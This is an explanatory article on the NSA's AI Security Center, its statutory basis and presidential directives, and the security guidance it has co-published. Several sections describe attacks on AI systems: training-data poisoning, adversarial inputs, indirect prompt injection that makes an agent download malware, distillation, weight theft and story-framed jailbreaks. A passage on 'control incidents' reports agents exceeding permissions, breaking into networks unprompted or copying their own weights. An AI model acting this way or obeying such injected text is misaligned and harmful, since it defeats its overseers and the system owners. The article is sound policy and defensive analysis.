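# Government AI security centres: how defending AI systems differs from regulating them

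## What it means to defend, advise, test or regulate

Several governments have given an intelligence or security agency the job of protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and manipulation. The clearest case is the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying and code-breaking. The NSA announced the centre in September 2023, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2024. Other public bodies test models or write standards, and some are regulators that can penalise companies. All these bodies use much of the same vocabulary and sometimes sign the same documents, but they differ greatly in what they can force others to do. That difference is important when judging whether a spy agency should have this work.

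Recent name changes make the American documents confusing to read. As Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, the federal government has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term some experts consider more aspirational than accurate. The web page of the NSA's AI Security Center is now titled *Super Intelligence Security Center*, and the page of the main civilian testing body, at NIST, is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That body was the US AI Safety Institute until it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it signed many of its agreements with companies under the CAISI name. The latest change seems to affect only the wording. SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, quoted part of CAISI's mission list at the earlier renaming,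 and the same items appear on the page today with "SI" in place of "AI".

### The American bodies

The NSA has two missions, which a 2019 NSA flyer calls "interconnected". Signals intelligence means collecting information that foreign adversaries want to keep secret. Cybersecurity means protecting America's national security information and systems from theft or damage. One officer leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force.

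The systems the NSA protects are legally called national security systems. The definition, in Title 44 of the U.S. Code (*Public Printing and Documents*), includes government systems used for intelligence, cryptology, military command and weapons, as well as those that hold classified information. It mostly excludes ordinary payroll and personnel software.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is responsible for defending civilian government networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates AI models, focusing on how they could contribute to hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons.

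Some of these arrangements are changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information, a news website, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House after coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The NSA is replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", including one for cybersecurity and another for AI. Matishak's *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (2026) reported that nobody had yet decided what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI Security Center.

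### Four public roles

Defending a system means working on it directly, by hunting for intruders, fixing security flaws, or ordering a vulnerable machine off the network. The defender deals with the system's owner, and whether the owner may refuse depends on whether it is part of the government.

A federal agency may not refuse a binding security directive, which the executive branch both issues and enforces. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out the NSA Director's role as National Manager for national security systems. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that President Trump signed it on 12 June 2026 and that it replaced directives from 1990 and 2022. According to the National Law Review, the memorandum lets the Director issue binding emergency directives to any federal agency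 and require immediate changes to how a covered system runs. The Department of Homeland Security holds a similar power over civilian systems. It issues "binding operational directives", which the U.S. Code defines as compulsory directions to an agency, and it may search federal systems for threats without the agency's permission or knowledge. If a civilian agency is slow to comply, the Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget office, is responsible for enforcement.

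In June 2026 the White House offered "willing" private companies partnerships to protect advanced AI (*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). Unlike an agency under orders, a company that declines goes without the help and otherwise carries on as before. Contractors fall between the two, because the legal definition of a national security system includes systems that a contractor operates for an agency. An order to the agency can therefore apply to machines that a private company runs.

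When a government body advises, it tells the owners of AI systems in general how to protect them, and the owners decide whether to follow the advice. In October 2026 the AI Security Center, CAISI, CISA and others published ten practices for handling incidents that occur while an organisation is training or evaluating AI. The agencies "strongly encourage" everyone who uses the technology to adopt them (NSA, 2026). An organisation that ignores them faces no penalty, though it remains exposed to the same risks. Advice can become compulsory when somebody with authority over the reader adopts it. The memorandum NSPM-12 made NIST's cybersecurity standards the compulsory minimum for national security systems, unless the committee that governs those systems decides otherwise. NIST has no power to impose the standards itself.

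Testing means measuring what a model can do, and it is directed at the model's developer. CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, such as those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a developer declines, the government can't examine the model before release. Refusal matters less after release, particularly if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, because anyone can then download them and run their own tests. The evaluations NIST lists include several Chinese models with published weights, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which CAISI could examine without their developers' cooperation. Consent therefore matters most in the weeks before release, when a bad result could still change what the developer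 does.

Of the four roles, regulating is the one a company cannot decline. A regulator has legal power to impose duties on companies, investigate them, and penalise breaches, for example with a fine or an order to stop. A binding directive to a federal agency is also compulsory, but the government issues it to manage its own computers, whereas regulation applies to private businesses, even those with no government contract.

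Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), illustrates several of these roles. It told CISA to issue binding directives for civilian government systems within 30 days. For AI developers, it called instead for a "voluntary framework" under which a company could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. It specifies that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order also has the NSA Director determine which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities, but it attaches no duty to this official judgement about a company's product.

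### What an attacker can do to an AI system

Security specialists sort attacks by which of three properties the attacker destroys. American law defines these properties in the same section that defines national security systems.

Confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to it. For an AI company, the obvious target for theft is the file of model weights. Training a leading model is very expensive, but a thief can copy the finished file for almost nothing and run the model on suitable computers. Confidentiality can also fail through ordinary use, as when a model trained on secret reports repeats parts of them to a user who asks in the right way.

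Integrity means guarding information against improper alteration or destruction. Suppose a military contractor trains a model to recognise vehicles in aerial photographs, and an attacker slips a few thousand doctored pictures into the training set so that the model labels any tank with a certain painted mark as a lorry. The model performs well in ordinary tests but fails when the attacker wants it to. This is harder to detect than tampering with ordinary software, because there was never a clean copy of the model to compare it with.

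Availability means that people can reliably use a system when they need it. An attacker can do harm without stealing or altering anything, for example by flooding a hospital's diagnostic model with junk requests until doctors can no longer use it.

The NSA also lists what needs protecting: the training data, the software frameworks for training, the models and their abilities, and the whole process of building and running them. It presents this work as an extension of existing secure software development practice. This fairly describes much of the work, but the older methods fail in cases like the doctored photographs.

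### Security and safety

AI security here means protecting the system from attackers, while AI safety means preventing harm from the system, whoever or whatever causes it. A model can have one without the other. A developer might guard its weights perfectly and still release a poorly trained model that gives patients dangerous advice, and a harmless translation program might be stored on an open server where anyone can copy it. A failure can also involve both. If the medical model gives a wrong dose because its developer was careless, that is a safety failure, but if the cause is that someone poisoned its training data, it is a security failure as well.

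The two overlap when the model itself can hack. Theft is then much more serious, because the thief gains a tool for further attacks and can try to remove the developer's restraints. A model can also cause an intrusion without being stolen. The October 2026 guidance covers "control incidents", in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers) do something significant in the real world that their user did not intend. The NSA's examples include an agent getting round restrictions to reach systems it has no permission to use, moving sensitive data somewhere it should not go, and exploiting a vulnerability it has found to break in. Such a break-in is like any other intrusion for the network's owner, but it is a safety failure for the developer because there was no attacker.

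Officials' definitions leave room for this overlap. The NSA describes its subject as "protecting SI systems from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The next sentence narrows this to "digital attacks, thefts, and damage". Without that limit, "doing the wrong thing" would cover every kind of misbehaviour by a model, and so most of AI safety. Under the narrower definition, an agent that breaks into a network unprompted is a problem for the network's defenders, but arguably not for those who secure the agent. Yet the AI Security Center put its name to guidance on such agents, so its work already goes somewhat beyond the narrow definition.

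### The announcement of September 2023

The phrase about learning, doing and revealing comes from General Paul Nakasone, then head of both the NSA and Cyber Command. He announced the AI Security Center at the National Press Club in Washington on 28 September 2023. The center would gather the NSA's scattered work on AI security inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the agency already worked with private industry. Breaking Defense reported that he put it there because AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility".

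Nakasone's first reason came from studies the NSA and Cyber Command had each just finished of how they would use AI. One finding, according to Matishak in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*, was a "clear need" to focus on securing it. The Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reports more specifically that the NSA study identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. Nakasone argued that the work fell naturally to the NSA, which already managed the security of the government's national security systems and had close ties with the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the US military. Both were increasingly buying and building AI.

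He also cited competition with other states, especially China. He said America led in AI but should not take its lead for granted. Clark (2023), in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, quoted his warning that adversaries who had stolen American intellectual property for decades would try to "co-opt our advances in AI and corrupt our application of it". The first concern is confidentiality and the second is integrity.

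It is less clear how much of this was already happening in 2023. Breaking Defense summarised the study as finding that adversaries were moving quickly to exploit weaknesses in American and allied AI. In the speech as quoted in Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* (2023), Nakasone said that adversaries were moving quickly to develop their own AI, but he gave its exploitation as a forecast: "we anticipate they will begin to explore and exploit vulnerabilities". On its current page, the NSA says "we know" that adversaries are using and testing tools against these systems, but it cites no incident. An intelligence agency may have good grounds that it cannot publish, but outsiders have to take the change from "anticipate" to "know" on trust.

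Nakasone did not specify the centre's leader, size or starting date, but he was more specific about its work. He said it would draw on foreign intelligence and contribute to best practices, guidelines, evaluation methods and risk frameworks, with the aim of "promoting" the secure adoption of AI in national security systems and among defence suppliers. It would also help companies understand threats to their intellectual property. Nearly all of this is advice, with some groundwork for testing. Clark, writing for the Defense Department's own news service, said the centre would "oversee" the development and integration of AI in national security systems, a much stronger role than any Nakasone listed. The NSA's power to give orders about those systems belongs to its Director, as National Manager, and applies to federal agencies.

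## What US law tells the NSA's AI Security Center to do

The AI Security Center's legal basis is section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2025. Congress passes an act like this for the spy agencies every year, and it passed this one in December 2024 as part of a much larger defence act. The section is under a page long, and AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text in its entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*. Congress has amended the section once, and the intelligence committees of both chambers have approved bills that would change the centre's role again.

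### Section 6504, clause by clause

The section opens by defining "counter-artificial intelligence", the threat the centre exists to counter, as techniques for extracting information about an AI system's behaviour or characteristics, or for learning how to manipulate it. The aim must be "to subvert the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that system or of an "adjacent system". Congress did not define "adjacent", but an email server connected to an AI assistant would be a clear example. An attacker could breach the server's confidentiality by learning which phrases make the assistant forward private messages.

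These words describe the preparation for an attack better than the attack itself. Someone who floods a hospital's diagnostic model with junk requests extracts nothing and doesn't need to learn anything about the model, so a literal reading of the definition would exclude the flood. The NSA is unlikely to read it so narrowly, and a later clause would let the centre deal with such attacks anyway.

The law then orders the NSA Director to set up the centre within 90 days, inside the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The deadline hardly mattered, since the NSA had announced the centre in 2023. The location may matter more. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA planned to begin its reorganisation in October 2026. If the Director abolishes the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in the process, the law will still require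 the AI Security Center to be part of it, so he would have to keep the parent centre in some form or ask Congress to change the clause.

The centre has two named functions. The first is to develop guidance to prevent or mitigate counter-AI techniques. Congress named no audience for this guidance, so the centre can write it for a hospital or an AI developer as readily as for the Air Force. The second is to promote secure ways of adopting AI among managers of national security systems and the defense industrial base. This function is for organisations that use AI, and it does not extend to a company that builds models but sells nothing to the military.

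A third clause adds whatever other functions the Director considers appropriate. He can use it to start research, joint exercises or model testing without going back to Congress, and the section does not require him to report doing so. The clause is probably also part of how the centre could put its name to the October 2026 guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions. When an agent breaks into a network unprompted, no outsider is trying to subvert anything, so the guidance has to rest on either "adoption" or this clause. But the clause only assigns work within an agency. It gives the NSA no new authority over private companies, and a court would be very unlikely to read "other functions" as including a power to fine AI developers.

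The last clause lets the Director close the centre, but no earlier than three years after enactment, in late December 2027. At least six months beforehand, he must send the congressional intelligence committees a report giving his reasons, including how effective the centre has been and what else the NSA could do with the resources. He could start this process by June 2027. The committees cannot veto the closure, but six months gives them time to object or to put conditions in the next year's bill. The original section requires no other report, so it obliges the Director to tell Congress how effective the centre is only if he wants to close it.

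### Three hard cases for the definition

Researchers on an academic red team attack a model to find and report its weaknesses, using the same methods as a hostile intruder. If the words "in order to subvert" refer to the motives of the people involved, the researchers are outside the definition, because they want the model repaired. If the words refer to what a technique is for, then a method of making a model leak its training data is counter-AI no matter who uses it.

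The law makes more sense if the words are read as describing techniques. The centre's job is to write guidance against methods of attack, and a defence against a method has to work no matter who uses that method. This reading doesn't hurt the researchers, because section 6504 forbids nothing. The definition would hurt them if Congress used it in a criminal law, because it makes no exception for people who have the owner's permission. Section 710 of a U.S. Senate bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is more careful. It describes an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit "without authorization".

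A competitor that copies a model through its outputs is harder to classify. In this method, usually called distillation, the competitor sends the model a very large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. This certainly extracts information about the system's behaviour, but it is arguable whether it subverts confidentiality, because the developer sells those answers to anyone with an account and the weights never leave its servers. But the developer's terms may forbid this use, the competitor may have opened thousands of false accounts to get round the limits, and it gains abilities that the developer meant to keep to itself. The false accounts seem to be the strongest ground for calling this a breach of confidentiality, since they defeat a restriction that the developer had put in place.

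Later texts mostly treat model extraction as covered. The Senate bill lists "model theft or extraction attacks" as examples of ways to exploit a vulnerability. In a June 2026 memorandum, the President told the centre to help companies against "malicious distillation attacks". The word "malicious" implies that some distillation is harmless, as when a company distils its own large model into a cheaper one, but the memorandum gives no test for distinguishing malicious distillation from the harmless kind.

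A user might talk a chatbot past its rules, for example by asking for forbidden instructions in the form of a story. He has learned how to manipulate the system, which satisfies half of the definition, but his purpose is to get the instructions. The weights are unchanged, the chatbot still works for everyone else, and no secret has come out unless the instructions were themselves secret. On a strict reading, he has broken the developer's rules without subverting the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. If he used the same technique to make a bank's chatbot show him other customers' accounts, he would clearly fall within the definition.

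Section 710 of the Senate bill would blur this distinction. Its examples include attacks designed to bypass an AI system's "safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms", a description that fits the storyteller. The section evidently treats defeating a model's safety training as damage to the model's integrity. That is a reasonable view, and it would make much of what developers call safety work part of security. But section 710 is narrow. It would have the NSA Director examine whether the government's existing process for reviewing newly found software flaws can handle flaws in AI, and it would not change the definition in section 6504.

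### What Congress dropped from the 2024 draft

The centre could have had a wider job. The Senate's earlier version, dated 3 June 2024 and preserved in AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), had the same definition, two functions and open-ended clause, plus three things that are missing from the law.

The largest was a research test bed, a secure computing environment where academics and private researchers could have studied AI security at a subsidised price. Other federal agencies could have used it at full cost. The draft required the Director to use, as far as practicable, infrastructure created under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

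The test bed would also have given researchers access to companies' proprietary models if the companies agreed. Outsiders can usually test a commercial model only through the public service, on the developer's terms, and may lose their accounts for trying to break it. The draft would have let the Director offer "potential contractual incentives" so that independent researchers could get access to models that vendors had volunteered. The NSA could have restricted publication of their findings only as far as needed to protect classified or proprietary information. That is a generous rule for a spy agency, though a vendor that defined "proprietary" broadly could still have used it to hold back an embarrassing result.

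The third item was a duty to coordinate with NIST's AI Safety Institute, which is now called CAISI. The two bodies still work together even without that duty, since both signed the October 2026 guidance. But they cooperate because their leaders choose to, and nothing in section 6504 would stop a future Director from ending it.

Congress gave no reason in the statute for cutting these items. Cost may have played a part, as may doubts about bringing academics and commercial models into a facility run by the NSA. The cuts removed the group the draft had put first, the outside researchers who would have been the test bed's main users. The enacted text focuses instead on guidance for organisations with systems to protect. Congress also added the closure rule, which was not in the draft. The law does not forbid the dropped items, however, and the Director could still build a test bed under the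 open-ended clause if he had the money and found willing vendors.

### The 2025 amendment on theft by foreign states

Congress gave the centre a further function a year later. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) records an amendment, enacted on 18 December 2025, that adds developing guidance to defend AI technologies from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries" to the centre's functions.

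The original definition depends on the attacker's technique, whereas the amendment depends on who the attacker is, whatever the technique. Suppose an engineer at an AI company memorises an unpublished training method and passes it to a foreign intelligence service. This is plainly technology theft by a foreign state, but calling it counter-AI would be a stretch, because he used no technique against any AI system. If he sold the method to an American rival instead, the new function would not apply.

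The hardest cases again involve distillation. A private laboratory in China that copies an American model may be acting for the Chinese government, with its approval, or purely for profit. Congress did not define "nation-state adversary" or explain how close the tie to a government has to be. The uncertainty matters little in practice, because advice that works against a foreign intelligence service will usually work against a company too.

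Section 6601 is more specific than section 6504 about what the guidance must contain. The Director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, concentrating on problems peculiar to protecting it from theft or sabotage by states. He must also work out which parts of the supply chain or the development process would most help an adversary that got into them, either by speeding up its own AI work or by letting it tamper with American systems. Finally, he must set out strategies for detecting such attacks and recovering from them. The second task is the most interesting, because a developer knows which of its secrets were expensive to discover but may not know which ones a foreign rival still lacks, and the NSA can draw on intelligence about that.

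While preparing the guidance, the Director "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" with other agencies, researchers and companies on "model safety and security", and may provide them with computing resources. This restores a small part of the test bed, without the subsidy or the protection for publishing. The collaboration clause is the first in the centre's statute to use the word "safety", but it adds nothing to what the Director must produce.

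Finally, the Director must publish the guidance, at "unclassified or classified levels", for the agencies, researchers and companies he considers appropriate. He could meet this duty by giving a classified paper to a few cleared employees at selected companies, and the public would have no way of knowing it existed. The argument for allowing this is that a public list of the weakest points in American AI development would help thieves. But outsiders cannot check whether the NSA has done the work at all, especially since Congress set no deadline for it.

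### The 2027 bills

The Senate Intelligence Committee sent its bill for 2027, S. 4615, to the full Senate on 20 May 2026. Section 704 would revive the test bed in much the same words as in 2024, including the subsidy, vendor consent and the protection for researchers who want to publish. It would not restore the duty to coordinate with the civilian institute.

The test bed would add "pre-deployment testing", meaning tests on models before their developers release them. The Director would then have to share guidance that vendors could choose to follow, covering both threats to the models and the ability of foreign actors to use them for hacking, weapons development or surveillance. Guarding against such misuse is different work from protecting a model from theft, so Section 704 would take the centre into evaluating dangerous capabilities, which CAISI already does.

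Section 704 appears to reuse the 2024 text without accounting for later changes, though the errors would be easy to fix. It would require the Director to use infrastructure from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also renumbers section 6504 as if section 6601 did not exist. If Congress enacted it unchanged, the law would have two paragraphs numbered (4), and the cross-references in the rules on anti-theft guidance would point to the test bed instead.

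Section 701 of the same bill would have the centre run a three-year pilot scheme for sharing intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 5 August, describes the recipients as "frontier" AI developers. The bill itself, however, covers those who develop or run AI models, or the infrastructure behind them, and who provide that service to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. It would therefore exclude a leading developer with no such customer, even if foreign spies wanted its model weights, but could include a small contractor with a modest model.

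The bill limits the scheme in several ways. The Director may not choose participants in a way that gives one company a commercial advantage over another, or exclude a company for its political views. Participation does not count as approval of a company's products. Companies may use the intelligence only against malicious foreign activity, and may not share it outside the scheme without permission. What companies tell the government in return is exempt from public disclosure laws, which keeps it from journalists and competitors. But section 701 does not limit how the information may be used, so it would not stop a regulator who obtained it from acting on it. The committee wanted the centre to pass on warnings without using the scheme to make rules, so the bill bars the scheme from setting "standards, requirements, or best practices" for AI development or deployment.

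The House Intelligence Committee had approved its own version by 24 July 2026, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026). The committee announced that the bill would "codify and expand" the centre's role. The centre has been in statute since 2024, so it is unclear what "codify" means here. It may refer to work the centre has taken on since then, but the announcement does not list the new tasks.

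Neither committee's version is law. Any final version will probably pass as part of the yearly defence act, as sections 6504 and 6601 did. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated 8 December 2026, includes an Intelligence Authorization Act for 2027. It also refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually means that negotiators from the two chambers have agreed on a compromise. That compromise might not keep what either committee wrote about the centre. An earlier Senate draft included the test bed, but the final act left it out.

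### The change of name

The federal switch to "super intelligence" follows an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He explained that the technology is "not artificial, it's super" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The NSA page with the centre's new name is undated and doesn't explain the change. The NSA was still issuing guidance under the old name in May 2025. The order is the obvious explanation for the new name, so the website probably changed after Trump signed it.

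The statute's wording did not change, because a president cannot rewrite an act of Congress by executive order. The order applies to official communications and "non-statutory documents", according to *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the President's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence". Congress would have to adopt any such definition, and the defence bill of 8 December still uses "artificial intelligence".

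The center's legal name is still the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, and its legal functions have not changed. The new name could mislead people about its scope. As Giella points out, AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities. Section 6504 applies to any AI system, even a simple one such as a program that sorts photographs of trucks.

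### Presidential directives behind the mandate

Congress added the centre to the NSA, which already took its instructions on security mainly from presidents. Executive Order 12333, signed by President Reagan in 1981, sets out the duties of each intelligence agency. The order gives the NSA its signals intelligence mission and, since a 2008 amendment, confirms the agency's Director as National Manager for national security systems. It also restricts what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans, which matters because the centre's industry partners are largely American companies.

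The post of National Manager goes back to National Security Directive 42, which the first President Bush signed in 1990 and NSPM-12 has now replaced. The directive made the Secretary of Defense responsible for the security of national security systems and the NSA Director the manager of that work. None of these documents treats AI as a separate subject, but they apply to AI because a model running on a classified network is part of a national security system, like any other software there.

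NSPM-11, signed a week before NSPM-12, deals with AI directly. President Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, according to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, an assessment from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) names the centre once, where it gives the NSA Director, "through the AI Security Center", and the heads of the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence community 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI.

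Besides giving advice, the government may use these partnerships to share threat intelligence, join companies in mock attacks on their systems, do security research that a company could not manage alone, and help protect data centres. It may also help with "personnel vetting", meaning checks on a company's staff. The company consents to this vetting, but the memorandum does not specify whether the employee must also consent.

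This offer does not fit well with section 6504, whose clause on secure adoption covers defence suppliers and the managers of government systems. Under the memorandum, AI companies would get support similar to that given to defence suppliers, whether or not they supply the military. The best legal basis for the offer is probably the voluntary collaboration in section 6601, together with the clause on other functions.

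In other parts of NSPM-11, which cover the government's own AI, the Director acts as National Manager. He, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October 2026 to prepare a strategy and baseline security practices for agencies with a national security role. The NSA also had to help produce standard methods for testing those agencies' AI systems by the same date. For this work, the memorandum defines AI security as protection "across the AI technology stack", from chips and data to finished applications, whereas section 6504 covers only AI systems and whatever is adjacent to them. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to include technical malfunctions and unintentional data loss, so an incident can occur without an attacker. No operative passage in the published text uses that term, but a classified annex, which the President ordered within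 90 days, may do so.

Presidential instructions are easier to undo than statutes. NSPM-11 rescinded the national security memorandum on AI that President Biden issued less than two years before. A new president could end the partnerships in the same way, but the centre and the duty to write guidance on theft would remain until the Director used the closure rule or Congress changed the law.

### The powers Congress did not give

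Section 6504, even as amended, does not let the centre force an AI company to hand over a model. The later texts that mention access to models make it depend on consent. In August 2026 a senior NSA official said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The official did not say which companies had joined the government's voluntary testing programme. The NSA may ask for every model, but a developer can legally refuse.

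The centre also has no power to set binding rules for AI companies or inspect their servers. Its statutory work is to develop guidance, promote good practice, identify weaknesses and share what it finds. Section 6504 does not require a company to tell the centre if a foreign intelligence service steals its model weights.

The section also contains no fines, orders to stop or criminal offences. The 2027 Senate bill would not add penalties for companies that decline the centre's help.

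The government has one strong means of pressure in this field, held by the agencies that buy AI. NSPM-11 tells the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or materially alter an AI system on which the military depends without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. Losing large defence contracts could hurt a company more than many fines would. But agencies hold this power only as customers, so they cannot use it against a developer that sells them nothing.

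## Security guidance for AI systems and whom it binds

The AI Security Center's main public product is written advice, which it has published since April 2024, usually with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of allied countries. Most of the advice deals with a few attacks. Private companies may ignore all of it, but the same recommendation can become an order for a federal agency.

### The attacks and the defences

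An attacker who poisons training data changes what a model learns, which damages its integrity. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) describes "split-view poisoning", which exploits the fact that developers often share very large image collections as lists of web addresses. If a site's owner lets its domain name lapse, an attacker can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. The next developer to download the collection trains on the attacker's picture. Buying enough lapsed domains to do harm costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some.

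The main defence is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. Whoever compiles the list publishes a hash for each picture, and developers discard any download that doesn't match. This catches pictures that an attacker swapped later, but not pictures that were already doctored when they were listed.

Other data sources need other defences. Wikipedia releases copies of its text twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just beforehand and leave volunteers no time to undo them. The agencies cite an analysis that found attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, and they suggest copying pages in random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. Material gathered from the open web has no trusted original to compare it with. The agencies suggest accepting an image and its caption only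 if the pair appears on many different sites, but they admit that filtering at this scale is "a best-effort endeavor".

Adversarial examples are inputs crafted to mislead a model that has finished training. An attacker might change a few details of a malicious program so that an AI virus scanner classes it as harmless, without altering the scanner itself. The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) recommends adversarial testing, in which an organisation attacks its own model, after each change to the model. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because testers find only the tricks they think of.

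Hidden instructions, or indirect prompt injections, work because a language model receives its owner's commands and the documents it is reading as one stream of text, and can treat a sentence in a document as a command. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NSA co-wrote, gives the example of a phishing email whose text causes an AI agent monitoring the inbox to download malware. The harm depends on what the agent can do. It may leak files it can read and destroy files it can delete.

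The 2024 sheet recommended checking and cleaning all input, which is difficult when a hostile instruction looks like ordinary prose. In 2026 the agencies called strict limits on an agent's permissions "critical". These limits help even when input checks miss a hostile instruction, because an agent without permission to install software cannot follow an emailed instruction to install malware.

Distillation, or copying a model through its outputs, threatens a developer's trade secrets even when nobody steals the weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models. It describes a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations",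 that hide where requests come from.

The agencies recommend that developers look for unusual patterns, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum usage, and share what they find with cloud companies and other developers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers to make the copied data less useful. However, a developer that mistakes an honest customer for a copier will give that customer worse answers without saying so.

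The advisory's evidence is hard for outsiders to check, and one detail looks wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025. The apparent error doesn't undermine the general charge, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

Theft of the weights is the most complete loss of confidentiality, because the thief gets the whole model. The 2024 sheet recommends encrypting the weights and keeping the keys in separate, tamper-resistant hardware. It also recommends storing the weights in an isolated part of the network and limiting access to a few people under "two-person control", so that nobody can open the store alone. This rule protects against a bribed employee as well as a hacker with one stolen password. A newer possibility is that an AI agent might itself copy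 the weights. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) recommends that developers find and restrict any channel through which an agent could do so.

### What the centre has published

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* came out on 15 April 2024. The centre wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The press release (NSA, 2024) says it is for owners of national security systems and companies in the defense industrial base. The guidance itself is for any organisation that runs somebody else's model on its own premises or in a private cloud, but not for those that only use an AI service another company operates.

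The sheet gives advice about weights, but it is not mainly for the companies that train leading models, whose servers hold the most valuable ones. It refers those companies to earlier international guidelines on design and development. Its practical advice for the organisations it does address is more ordinary: to get a threat model from the developer (an account of who might attack the system and how), inspect an imported model in an isolated environment before using it, and hire outsiders to try to break in.

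The same group of agencies, except Canada's, published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. Its readers include civilian agencies and critical infrastructure operators as well as the military and its suppliers. It recommends hashes, and also that anyone who changes a dataset digitally sign the new version, so that investigators can trace a bad change to a person. It also says organisations should strongly consider requiring suppliers of data and models to certify that their products contain no data known to be compromised. Such a certificate is fairly easy to give, because a supplier that has not looked for poisoned data can honestly say it knows of none.

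The sheet is weaker on telling an attack from data drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as training data goes out of date. The agencies advise that slow changes in performance probably mean drift and abrupt ones probably mean an attack. An attacker could defeat this rule by poisoning the data a little at a time. The rule would also miss an attack like the painted mark on the tanks, where the model performs normally until the mark appears.

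On 3 December 2025 the NSA joined CISA, Australia and others in publishing principles for AI in operational technology, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, power lines and assembly robots. Confidentiality is a lower priority in these settings than safe, continuous operation. A leaked reading from a water plant may do little harm, but a wrong AI output can open a valve, and operators can't always shut the plant down while they investigate.

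Most of the new documents in 2026 were about AI agents. Agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (CISA and the NSA) released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 30 April. In one of its scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts, and an attacker gains all its powers by breaking into a minor tool it uses. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each step.

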